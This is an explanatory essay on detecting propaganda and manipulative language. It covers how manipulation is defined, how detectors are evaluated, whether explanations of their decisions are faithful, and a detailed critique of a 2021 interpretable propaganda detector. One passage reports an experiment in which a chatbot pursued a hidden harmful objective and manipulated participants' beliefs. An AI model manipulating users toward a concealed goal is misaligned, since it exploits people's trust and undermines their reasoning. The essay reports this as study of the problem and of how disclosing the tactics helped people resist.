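# Interpretable and black-box detection of persuasive and manipulative language, and whether feature-based explanations can be trusted

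## What counts as manipulative language and what an explanation must show

Detecting manipulative language is a task in natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language. A detector takes in a news article, a social media post or a chat message and returns a label, such as "propaganda" or "not propaganda", usually with a probability. Researchers build detectors in two main ways. A feature-based classifier uses features, which are named properties of the text that a person can understand, such as the number of loaded words per hundred words or the number of sources cited. A black-box model, which today nearly always means a neural network, takes in the words themselves and computes the label in a way that people cannot follow. Labelling a text manipulative amounts to accusing its writer, so people tend to want reasons for the label.

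### Persuasion, propaganda and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses persuasion as the broadest term, covering any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the target's scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or degrades the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate causing of a false belief, is a type of manipulation. Coercion is not, because it works by taking options away. The study also distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. An attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. A harmful outcome occurs only if the attempt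 works and the change is against the person's interests, which a detector cannot observe from the text alone.

These definitions are usable, but philosophers have not agreed on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has clear counterexamples. If manipulation has to be covert, nagging and guilt trips do not count, since the target notices them. If it has to involve a trick, peer pressure does not count. If any non-rational influence counts, so do graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulative. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a 2023 review, reached a similar result from the technical side. It found that the possible notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent,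 covertness and harm, and that no consensus definition exists.

Propaganda is usually defined by its purpose. Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection*, take their definition from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which in 1938 described propaganda as opinion or action deliberately designed to influence others towards predetermined ends. This definition does not require falsehood or harm. Read literally, it covers a public-health slogan that rests on true claims and impairs nobody's reasoning, so a text can be propaganda without being manipulative. Detectors mostly have a narrower target, propaganda techniques, which are named persuasive devices such as loaded language, appeal to fear or whataboutism (answering a charge by accusing the opponent of hypocrisy). Da San Martino and colleagues hold that software can find these techniques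 directly in the text, but that identifying the intent behind a campaign requires evidence beyond single texts, such as signs that the accounts spreading it are acting together.

More generally, a text alone may not be enough to determine whether it is manipulative. On some philosophical accounts, a manipulator offers reasons that he or she believes are bad. Two people can then publish the same sentence, one in good faith and one not, and only the second manipulates. On rival accounts, it matters whether the belief or emotion that the text induces is faulty, which depends on the facts of the situation. For example, making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what that person plans to do is seriously wrong. On either kind of account, identical texts can deserve different verdicts, but a detector given only the text must classify them the same way.

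Annotators, the people who label texts for training and testing, run into this difficulty. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) compares two schemes for labelling English tweets about Russia's war on Ukraine. One, from *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025), lists rhetorical techniques. The other, which Stähelin and colleagues devised, sorts tweets by what the author was trying to achieve. Annotator agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.594 for techniques and 0.309 for intents, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two schemes did not cover the same propaganda tweets, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, Stähelin and colleagues report that annotators often disagreed because several intents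 were plausible at once, not because the guidelines were unclear. On one tweet, three votes went to delegitimising an opponent, two to shifting blame and two to distorting reality.

Technique labels also have problems. Sahitaj and colleagues re-examined tweets that an earlier project had labelled as propaganda and found that some shared the wording of propaganda but were actually analysis or irony. El-Sayed and colleagues, in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice because a single conversation often contains both. Bassi, Fomsgaard and Farina (2024), in *Decoding Persuasion*, a survey of detection methods, found no theoretically grounded distinction between virtuous and vicious persuasion in the work they covered. A detector therefore learns to reproduce labels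 that only approximate manipulation, and how closely they match it is unknown.

### A classifier whose arithmetic a person can check

Suppose a feature-based classifier finds 4 loaded words, 1 exclamation mark and 2 cited sources in a short article. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. During training, an algorithm picks the weights that best fit a collection of labelled texts. In this invented example, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.6, and the constant is −1.

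| Feature | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cited sources | 2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 |
| Score | | | 0.1 |

The logistic function turns a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0.1 gives about 0.52, so a detector that flags everything above 0.5 narrowly flags this article. Without the exclamation mark, the score drops to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the detector no longer flags it. If the article kept the exclamation mark but cited a third source, the probability would be 0.38.

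The last column of the table shows the whole computation of the score. Each feature contributes exactly its weight times its count, so a reader can check the total by hand. This breakdown is exact only for the score, not for the probability, because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. One more loaded word always adds 0.5 to the score, but it raises a probability of 0.50 by about 12 percentage points and a probability of 0.98 by less than one.

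This way of adding up contributions fails for a neural network. The network also multiplies inputs by weights and adds them up, but it then applies a nonlinear function to the sums, most simply one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and feeds the results into further sums. For example, a single unit might output the number of loaded words minus the number of cited sources, or zero if that is negative. For the article above, the output is 4 − 2 = 2. Removing only the loaded words lowers it to 0, so they seem to contribute 2. Removing only the sources raises it to 4, so they seem to contribute −2. These contributions add up to 0, but the output is 2. If negative numbers were not replaced with zero, the loaded words would contribute 4 and the sources −2, which add up to the output of 2. With the replacement, a feature's contribution depends on what else is in the text, so dividing the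 output among the features requires choosing a convention.

Real networks contain millions of weights or more, and their inputs are long lists of numbers that stand for words. Reading the weights would not help anybody, a point that *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) makes about diagnostic systems. So people turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Some are attributions, which are numerical estimates, from methods such as LIME and SHAP, of how much each word or feature contributed. Others are rationales, which are explanations that a language model writes in ordinary sentences.

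### Precision, recall and the always-yes rule

We need to know how well a detector classifies texts before we assess its explanations. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positive, meaning that they carry the label the detector is looking for. Recall is the share of positive texts that the detector flags. If 30 texts out of 100 are propaganda, and a detector flags 40 texts, 24 of them correctly, its precision is 24/40 = 0.6 and its recall is 24/30 = 0.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is about 0.69. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a high F1 requires both good precision and good recall.

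A detector can still get a respectable F1 without looking at the text. Suppose it follows the always-yes rule, which flags every text, and let p be the share of texts that are positive. Its recall is 1 because it catches every positive text, and its precision is p because that share of its flags is correct. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.46 in the example above, where p = 0.3. No other rule that ignores the text does better on average. A rule that flags a random share q of the texts has precision p and recall q, so its F1 is about 2pq/(p + q), which increases with q and is highest when q = 1. A detector should therefore at least beat the always-yes rule.

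The always-yes rule's F1 depends on p, the share of texts that are propaganda. In QProp, a collection of 51,294 news articles that Da San Martino and colleagues describe, 5,737 articles count as propaganda, and the rule scores only 0.20. Half of the test tweets that Stähelin and colleagues used are propaganda, so the rule would score 0.67 at separating propaganda from other tweets. An F1 of 0.60 would be a solid result on QProp, but on the tweets it would be worse than flagging everything. A detector's F1 also depends on p. One that catches 80% of propaganda and wrongly flags 10% of other texts has an F1 of 0.84 when half the texts are propaganda and 0.59 when a tenth are. Some authors instead report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The always-yes rule scores zero on the class it never predicts, so with two classes its macro-F1 is half its F1, or p/(1 + p).

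### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should separate two properties of an explanation that many had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. A language model trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge wrongly believes that it shows why a model rated a defendant likely to reoffend.

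Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore doesn't test its faithfulness, and neither does checking whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust verdicts with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A proper test has to involve the model. One common test, called erasure, deletes the words that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the verdict changes.

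Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation of a complicated model is an approximation that loses information, so it will misdescribe what the model does on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. A method might be good enough for film reviews but useless for question answering. Even in the logistic example, where the table shows the exact arithmetic behind the score, a platform that showed users only the line about loaded words would be giving them an approximation, because it would omit the 1.2 that the two cited sources took off the score.

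They also argue that a model labelled "inherently interpretable" should be tested before the label is trusted. A companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), examines models that first select some words from a text and then decide from those words alone. Although the selected words are provably the only input to the decision, the selecting part can encode the answer in the pattern of its selections. On a set of film reviews, a second classifier that received only the positions of the selected words recovered the model's verdict 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This does not prove that the model used the pattern, but it shows that the design does not rule it out. An explanation can therefore be faithful in the technical sense and still mislead its reader.

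### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks nobody should rely on such approximations for decisions with serious consequences. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would equal the model, and the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong has no grounds to trust it for any particular case.

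An explanation can match a model's verdicts and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can mimic one that does not. Similarly, an explanation based on loaded words might match the verdicts of a propaganda detector that responds to the outlet's name.

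Rudin also argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth where the data are structured and the features naturally meaningful. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the models helped the team correct errors in the data and get better results. For predicting arrests in Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well as COMPAS, which has 130 or more inputs. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors add that a problem may have many models of nearly equal accuracy, which they call the Rashomon set, and that one can choose a readable model from among them. She acknowledges that building an interpretable model takes more computation and expertise. She proposes barring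 black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least requiring organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform.

The condition about structured data is very important for text. Age and number of arrests are already recorded in a table, but somebody has to define a feature such as appeal to fear and find a way to measure it in a news article. Rudin's examples don't show whether a classifier built this way can perform as well as a neural network, so that has to be tested by experiment.

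The most persuasive replies to Rudin accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they still have value. Hatherley and colleagues note that scientific models and idealisations are literally false and still give understanding. They cite one experiment in which post-hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input, and another in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system marked the image regions that had influenced it. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a similar case for scientific research, provided researchers validate the explanations and state their limits. This condition matters because Oh also reports a proof that widely used attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how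 a network behaves. Post-hoc methods are also practical because, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, they work on models that already exist, which helps when a court wants an explanation after the fact.

These replies show that an approximate explanation can be useful. "Must be wrong" is also too strong, because the argument shows only that an explanation simpler than the model fails somewhere, and it can still be right about the verdict at hand. But the radiology result cannot show that the marked regions were the model's real reasons, because the imaginary system with the highlighted commas would also have produced an improvement. That may not matter much to a moderator who wants help spotting bad flags, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to contest the grounds on which a platform removed their post.

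### Who needs an explanation

Readers are the largest audience for explanations. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Participants who saw the chatbot's manipulative tactics named and explained on screen shifted their beliefs towards its objective 78% less than those who did not. The experiment compared the full set of disclosures with none, so it did not measure how much the explanations added to the warning alone. Moderators, who have to confirm or overturn a flag, need to see which passage prompted it. Auditors need to know what the detector relies on across thousands of texts, including features its makers never intended it to use.

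Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a hosting service to send the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The statement must give the facts and circumstances behind the decision, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under that ground, and how to appeal. The duty has exceptions, including one for deceptive commercial content in bulk. The duty arguably does not cover a warning label that leaves a post as visible as before.

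This list does not require feature weights or attributions, or proof that an explanation is faithful to the model. One could argue that an unfaithful explanation misstates the facts on which the platform relied, but this is not explicit in the article. The requirements are stricter for the ground of the decision. A platform that removes lawful propaganda must cite one of its own rules and explain why the post breaks it, and reporting that a model scored the post 0.52 would hardly be enough.

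### Three questions for any explanation

The explanation "flagged because it contains four loaded words" can be wrong in three places, and each requires a separate question.

An explanation can mislead if the software measured a feature incorrectly. A word list may count "terrorist" in a plain court report, or an insult that the author quotes in order to condemn it. The calculation that follows is exact, but its input does not measure what the feature's name suggests. A concept bottleneck model, which scores named concepts and then decides from those scores alone, carries the same risk because a neural network may produce the scores.

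One question is whether the model uses the feature as the explanation states. For logistic regression, the table of contributions shows this completely. For a black-box model, this property is called faithfulness, and it must be tested with methods such as erasure, which can usually establish it only to some degree and not for every text.

An explanation must show that the feature it cites has something to do with manipulation. Stähelin and colleagues found that four language models, before any training on the task, were hypersensitive to words such as "nazi" in tweets about the war, and often assigned those tweets to a propaganda category even when they were news reports or critical commentary. Even if the count of such words were correct and the model really depended on it, the explanation would give no good reason to call the tweet propaganda. Some features of this kind are shortcuts,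 cues that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to manipulation. If the propaganda in a collection happens to come from outlets that use many exclamation marks, a classifier will give exclamation marks a positive weight, and the table of contributions will report that weight accurately. Finding out that the feature is a shortcut requires testing the classifier on texts from other outlets.

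## Detecting eighteen propaganda techniques from grammar, sentiment and position

*Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* (Yu, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2021) presents a propaganda detector designed to earn people's trust by explaining its decisions. It checks each sentence of a news article for propaganda and labels the technique used. Most of its features are easy to understand, such as whether a sentence is a question or how negative its words are. Later neural networks have scored higher, but the study still matters here because it shows that a model can be hard to understand even when its features are not.

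### Labels on phrases instead of outlets

Before 2019, most propaganda datasets gave every article the label of the outlet that published it. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, objected that propagandistic outlets sometimes run objective articles to gain credibility, while reputable outlets sometimes push an agenda. They hired a professional annotation company to mark the exact words in which an article uses a propaganda technique. They chose professionals over cheaper crowdsourcing because, in early trials, ordinary annotators tended not to recognise propaganda for views they shared. The resulting Propaganda Techniques Corpus (PTC) contains 451 articles, with about 350,000 words in total.

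The annotators worked from a list of eighteen techniques. Some are a matter of wording: loaded language (emotionally charged words, such as "childish shouting"), name calling, slogans, repetition, exaggeration or minimisation, flag-waving (appeals to national feeling), thought-terminating clichés (such as "it is what it is"), and deliberate vagueness. The rest are mostly bad arguments: appeal to fear, appeal to authority, bandwagon (everyone else is doing it), black-and-white fallacy (pretending there are only two options), causal oversimplification, red herring (changing the subject), straw man (refuting a distorted version of the opponent's position), reductio ad Hitlerum (linking an idea to a hated group), whataboutism, and doubt (questioning someone's credibility). Da San Martino and colleagues left out techniques that nobody can judge from the article alone, such as card stacking (presenting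 only the facts that favour one side), so a detector trained on the corpus does not learn to detect propaganda by omission.

Even professionals found the task hard. Two teams of two annotators each covered about half the articles. Within the teams, agreement on which words to mark was 0.30 and 0.34 on the gamma measure, where 1 means perfect agreement, and it fell to 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique had to match as well. Da San Martino and colleagues note that gamma is a pessimistic measure but still call these values low. One annotator often missed a passage that the other had marked, but they seldom gave the same words different labels. Each team then reviewed every case with a third person and settled on final labels, keeping 53% of the passages that only one annotator had spotted. The whole process took 395 hours.

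The corpus is also unbalanced across techniques and sources. Loaded language and name calling make up just over half of the 7,485 labelled passages, while straw man has 15 and bandwagon 17. Of the 451 articles, 372 come from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, lists as propagandistic. One of these outlets, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133 articles. A classifier could therefore do fairly well by learning the habits of a few publishers.

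### Six kinds of feature

Yu and colleagues first classified sentences by whether they contained at least one of the eighteen techniques. They described each sentence with six kinds of features.

| Feature | What it records | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Position | How far into the article the sentence comes | Counting |
| Similarity to the title | How close the two are in meaning | Neural network |
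| Stance towards the title | Agrees, disagrees, discusses or is unrelated | Neural network |
| Grammar | Types of clause and phrase in the sentence | Parser |
| Sentiment | Positive, neutral, negative and overall scores | Word list with rules |
| Article score | How likely the whole article is to be propaganda | Proppy, an earlier detector |

The reasons for these choices are mostly common sense. Many readers stop before the end of an article, so a writer who wants to influence them has reason to make the point early. Readers also see the title first, so it may matter whether a sentence supports it or departs from it. Grammar helps detect techniques that tend to take a particular form. Doubt, for instance, often comes as a question, as when a candidate asks of a rival, "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" The parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, labels structures such as direct questions,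 noun phrases and parentheses. Sentiment should help detect loaded language, which by definition uses emotional words.

The article score needs more explanation. Proppy is a system that monitors online news and sorts articles about the same event by how propagandistic they look. Barrón-Cedeño, Da San Martino and colleagues (2019), in *Proppy*, describe its core as a maximum entropy classifier, which is another name for logistic regression, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Its inputs include:

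- words and runs of two or three words, weighted so that those common to all articles count for less
- the frequency of words from published lists, such as lists of hedges and of subjective words
- every sequence of three characters, along with measures of vocabulary richness and readability
- 130 further features from earlier research, covering matters such as sentiment, bias and moral language

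Proppy outputs a number between 0 and 1, which Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues call the propaganda index. On a standard dataset, it reached an F1 of 96.72, compared with 88.21 for an earlier system that used only words and short runs of words. (F1 scores in this section are on a scale from 0 to 100.) Zhang, Da San Martino and colleagues (2019), in *Tanbih*, report an F1 of 82.89 for a similar classifier trained on 51,000 articles and tested on another 10,000.

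These high scores measure agreement with labels for whole outlets. The dataset behind the 96.72 has articles from only eight sources, two of them propagandistic, so a classifier would score very well just by recognising the style of those two. Yu and colleagues mention that the earlier word-based system worked well only on sources in its training data. Their own detector takes Proppy's score as an input, which brings back the outlet labels that the phrase-level corpus was supposed to replace.

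The score is also a poor explanation. It is the same for every sentence in an article, so it cannot explain why one sentence is propaganda and the next is not. Telling a reader that a sentence was flagged because the article looks like propaganda is also nearly circular.

### Better than flagging everything, by eleven points

Yu and colleagues tested the detector on 3,967 sentences, of which 1,040 contained propaganda. They compared it with two neural networks from the 2019 study. One was BERT, a Google language model trained on large amounts of text, which researchers adapt to particular tasks. The other was the multi-granularity network (MGN), a version of BERT that simultaneously learns to classify sentences and to find the exact propagandistic phrases. The table also includes the F1 of the always-yes rule.

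| Detector | Test sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 | Always-yes F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, features only | 3,967 | 40.97 | 73.27 | 52.55 | 41.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, with sentence embeddings | 3,967 | 49.41 | 80.87 | 61.34 | 41.5 |
| BERT, from Da San Martino and colleagues | 4,265 | 63.20 | 53.16 | 57.74 | 38.6 |
| MGN, from Da San Martino and colleagues | 4,265 | 60.41 | 61.58 | 60.98 | 38.6 |

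The features alone beat the always-yes rule by 11 points, so they clearly carry some information. But the detector flags about 1,860 sentences, nearly half the test set, and about 1,100 of these flags are wrong. BERT misses more propaganda, but 63% of its flags are correct. This difference in precision matters for a system that labels people's writing as propaganda and gives reasons, because every wrong flag comes with an explanation of something the annotators did not find.

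Sentence embeddings raised the F1 from 52.55 to 61.34. An embedding is a list of hundreds of numbers with which a neural network represents the meaning of a sentence, and people can't interpret these numbers. The network that produced them was not trained on propaganda. The gain of 8.79 points is about as large as the 8.72 points gained by adding all the other features to Proppy's score. Yu and colleagues got the best results by adding the embeddings and dropping the interpretable stance feature, possibly because stance was somewhat inconsistent with the embeddings.

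Yu and colleagues call this result a new state of the art on the basis of a weak comparison. They write that they used the original division of the data, but their test set has 3,967 sentences and the 2019 study's has 4,265. Propaganda also makes up 26% of the sentences in their test set, compared with 24% in the earlier one, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. If MGN had kept the same recall and false positive rate on the newer test set, its F1 would have been about 62.4, higher than 61.34. A neural model in *Leveraging Declarative Knowledge in Text and First-Order Logic for Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2020) had also already beaten MGN by 4.89 points on its own test set. Later work does support combining features with a language model. AI4Media (2023), a European research network, reports sentence-level scores of 72 and 68 on later versions of the corpus for models that add linguistic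 features to neural networks.

### What each feature contributes

To find out which features matter, Yu and colleagues removed them one after another without putting any back.

| Features remaining | F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds | 52.55 | |
| Without position | 52.45 | 0.10 |
| Also without similarity to the title | 51.83 | 0.62 |
| Also without stance | 50.86 | 0.97 |
| Also without grammar | 46.87 | 3.99 |
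| Also without sentiment (Proppy's score alone) | 43.83 | 3.04 |

The researchers conclude that grammar is the best feature and that all the features help, but the evidence that position helps is weak. The published precision and recall imply that, in a test set of almost 4,000 sentences, the detector made one fewer correct flag and three more wrong ones when position was removed. That difference could easily be due to chance.

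The ranking also depends on the order of removal. Grammar was removed while sentiment was still included, but when sentiment was removed, only Proppy's score remained. If two features carry some of the same information, removing one lowers performance only slightly while the other remains. Reversing the order could therefore change the drops, perhaps enough to put sentiment ahead of grammar. A fairer test would remove each feature from the full set separately, or average over many orders.

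Proppy's score alone gets 43.83, only about two points more than flagging every sentence. It flags either all the sentences in an article or none of them, and at this setting it flags about two thirds of all test sentences.

### Naming the technique

The detector explains its decisions mainly by naming a technique, so the name needs to be right. Yu and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the detector labelled each sentence as one of the eighteen techniques or as "non-propaganda". They used the sentence embeddings here too because many techniques had few examples. The last column of the table gives the F1 of a rule that assigns the technique in question to every sentence.

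| Technique | Test sentences | F1 | F1 of labelling every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 303 | 24.95 | 14.2 |
| Appeal to fear | 86 | 19.41 | 4.2 |
| Flag-waving | 65 | 17.63 | 3.2 |
| Name calling | 146 | 17.20 | 7.1 |
| Doubt | 66 | 10.20 | 3.3 |
| Repetition | 143 | 5.05 | 7.0 |
| Whataboutism | 21 | 4.32 | 1.1 |
| Red herring | 11 | 0.00 | 0.6 |
| Vagueness | 5 | 0.00 | 0.3 |
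| Bandwagon | 3 | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| Straw man | 1 | 0.00 | 0.1 |

The detector does best on loaded language, as expected, since this technique consists of emotional words and has the most examples. Even so, only about a third of the sentences that the detector labels as loaded language have that label in the corpus. On repetition, the detector does worse than the rule that labels every sentence, because no feature compares a sentence with any other sentence except the title. The four techniques with a score of zero have at most 11 test sentences each, which is too few to tell much about how well the detector finds them.

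The overall average of 42.88 hides most of this because it weights each label by its number of sentences, and almost three quarters of the sentences are not propaganda. For the 1,040 propaganda sentences, the weighted average is about 15. The detector also correctly labelled only 37% of the clean sentences and assigned a propaganda technique to the other 1,855. The yes-or-no version with embeddings wrongly flagged only about 860, so requiring an explanation in the form of a named technique more than doubled the number of false positives.

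Finding a propaganda technique in a text is much harder than naming the technique in a passage already marked as propaganda. *SocCogCom at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) describes a system that combined BERT with measures of emotion and scored 77.2 on loaded language, but the organisers had supplied the propaganda passages. More recent neural models, such as those of Eren, Shakeel and Sharma in *Fine-Grained Sentence-Level Propaganda Detection in News Articles*, still use a shorter list of 14 techniques for the full task.

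### Understandable features in an opaque classifier

Suppose that every feature were accurate. A reader would still want to know how the detector gets from the features to a verdict, and here it differs from the logistic regression of the previous section. Yu and colleagues used a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel. During training, this method selects some of the training sentences, called support vectors, and gives each a coefficient, which is positive for propaganda and negative for other sentences. The score of a new sentence is

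s(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here x is the list of the new sentence's feature values, xᵢ is the list for the i-th support vector, cᵢ is that vector's coefficient, and γ and b are constants. The exponential is 1 when the two sentences have identical features and shrinks towards 0 as their features differ more. The detector flags the sentence if its score is above zero, which roughly means it resembles the stored propaganda sentences more than the stored clean ones.

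This formula has no weight for negative sentiment. Making a sentence more negative brings it closer to some support vectors and takes it further from others, and the effect on the score depends on all its other features. As with a neural network, there is therefore no exact table of how much each feature contributes to the score.

The model may have been almost linear, despite the exponential in its formula. Yu and colleagues tried only two values of γ, 0.001 and 0.0001. Each sentence has about forty feature values. If these are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two typical sentences is about 80, so γ times this distance is at most 0.08. In that range the exponential is almost a straight line. Because the coefficients of a support vector machine sum to zero, the terms that contain the square of x cancel, leaving roughly an ordinary weighted sum. A linear classifier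 would then probably have done about as well, and anyone could have read its weights. Rudin wants researchers to try this kind of model first, but Yu and colleagues report no comparison with one.

What they offer instead is a chart of how strongly each feature goes together with each technique. For a feature f and a technique T, where T is 1 if the sentence contains the technique and 0 if not, they compute the covariance

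cov(f, T) = p(1 − p)(E[f | T = 1] − E[f | T = 0])

where p is the share of sentences that contain the technique and the expression in the last brackets is the difference between the average value of the feature in sentences with the technique and in sentences without it. The formula follows from the definition of covariance, E[fT] − E[f]E[T]. The term E[fT] equals p·E[f | T = 1], and E[f] is the average of the two group means, weighted by p and 1 − p. The calculation used 16,137 sentences from the training and development data, with the features rescaled to a common spread.

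Some patterns in the chart are sensible. Loaded language is associated with positive and negative sentiment, and doubt with certain grammatical categories. Position is associated with more than half of the techniques, although removing it from the detector made almost no difference. Both can be true because the covariance is calculated only from the annotated sentences, so the chart would be the same if the always-yes rule replaced the support vector machine. The chart is useful for describing the corpus, but it cannot explain any of the classifier's decisions.

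The chart is limited even as a description of the corpus. The factor p(1 − p) makes covariances small for rare techniques. If loaded language occurs in 10% of sentences and their negative sentiment is half a standard deviation higher than elsewhere, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. Straw man occurs about once in 1,400 sentences, so even a difference of a full standard deviation gives only about 0.0007. Yu and colleagues removed everything below 0.001, so the chart would omit this stronger association. They also dropped the plus and minus signs, so a reader cannot tell whether a technique tends to come early or late in an article.

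Some of the same researchers later patented a detector that does use covariance scores to choose a technique for each sentence (Nakov, Da San Martino and Yu, 2025, *Explainable propaganda detection*). In one version, the software adds up each technique's scores over all features and picks the technique with the highest total, or "none" if every total is too low. Listing the scores would then be a faithful explanation, since they determine the choice. But the patent also allows exceptions, such as preferring "repetition" to a higher-scoring "exaggeration" when the previous sentence also contained exaggeration, and its example screen for readers shows only the names of techniques. The patent gives no accuracy figures for this method, and the 2021 performance scores don't apply to it because they were measured on the support vector machine.

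Several of the features are also computed by neural networks. "Disagrees with the title" is only as reliable as the network that classifies stance, and mistakes can be common. A stance classifier that Zhang and colleagues built for their news site had an F1 of 98.81 for unrelated texts but only 49.76 for disagreement. The propaganda detector uses a different model, but the gap shows how much harder it is to recognise disagreement than a change of topic.

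### The case for naming the technique

The researchers have a good reply to much of this. They want to show readers which sentence is propagandistic and which technique it uses, and readers can check that against the text. *Explainable propaganda detection* gives the example of a sentence that calls an ambassador "pompous" and is labelled "name calling". Readers can judge whether the label fits without knowing the support vectors behind it. A correct label also explains how the sentence is manipulative, which feature weights do not. For example, knowing that a sentence is 12% of the way into the article doesn't explain what makes it manipulative, even if the model used that fact.

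They also argue that labelling an article "propaganda" without explanation is unlikely to persuade a reader who agrees with it, because people readily accept information that fits their beliefs and resist information that does not. Da San Martino and colleagues add that seeing techniques named could teach readers to spot them on their own. Neither study tested these effects on readers.

This defence works for a reader or moderator who has the sentence in front of them, provided the label is usually right. In 2021 the label was usually wrong, and a reader who trusts the software may well see name calling in a sentence simply because it has that label. An auditor who wants to know whether the detector depends on the style of Freedom Outpost also needs to know what the model used, which the name of a technique doesn't show.

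A technique label can also need justification, especially for a technique like doubt, which can look much like ordinary criticism of a politician. Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues (2025) write in *PropXplain* that research had still paid little attention to explanations that justify the label. One way to supply them is to have experts record the rhetorical features of each sentence, which are finer-grained than techniques. Hamilton (2024) proposed this in *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features*, with a list of 22 features for an existing collection of propaganda techniques.

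## What expert-labelled rhetorical features cost

Hamilton, Longo and Božić (2024) wanted to use rhetorical features such as metaphor, irony and hyperbole to detect propaganda. No software at the time could extract the full range of these features, so they paid linguists to label examples by hand. Their study is mainly useful as a record of what that labelling costs and how often the labels are wrong.

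### Twenty-two features from a handbook

The features come from *Rhetorical Style* (2011), a handbook by the rhetoric scholar Jeanne Fahnestock. Hamilton and colleagues used its parts on word choice and on sentences, and left out the other two because they wanted features that apply to single sentences. This gave them 22 features, nearly all with 3 to 14 possible properties, and about 125 properties in total. The feature "tropes" (figures of speech) has 14, including metaphor, irony, hyperbole and euphemism. "Mood" records whether a sentence is, for example, a statement, a question or a command. The hypothesis is that propaganda techniques consist of such components and should therefore correlate with them.

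To see how hard the labelling would be, the researchers tried it on 15 sentences in a spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a drop-down menu for each feature. The definitions were on separate sheets, so they constantly had to scroll and switch between sheets. They estimated that labelling 1,000 sentences would take a year of 40-hour weeks, which is about two hours per sentence, or nearly six minutes per feature.

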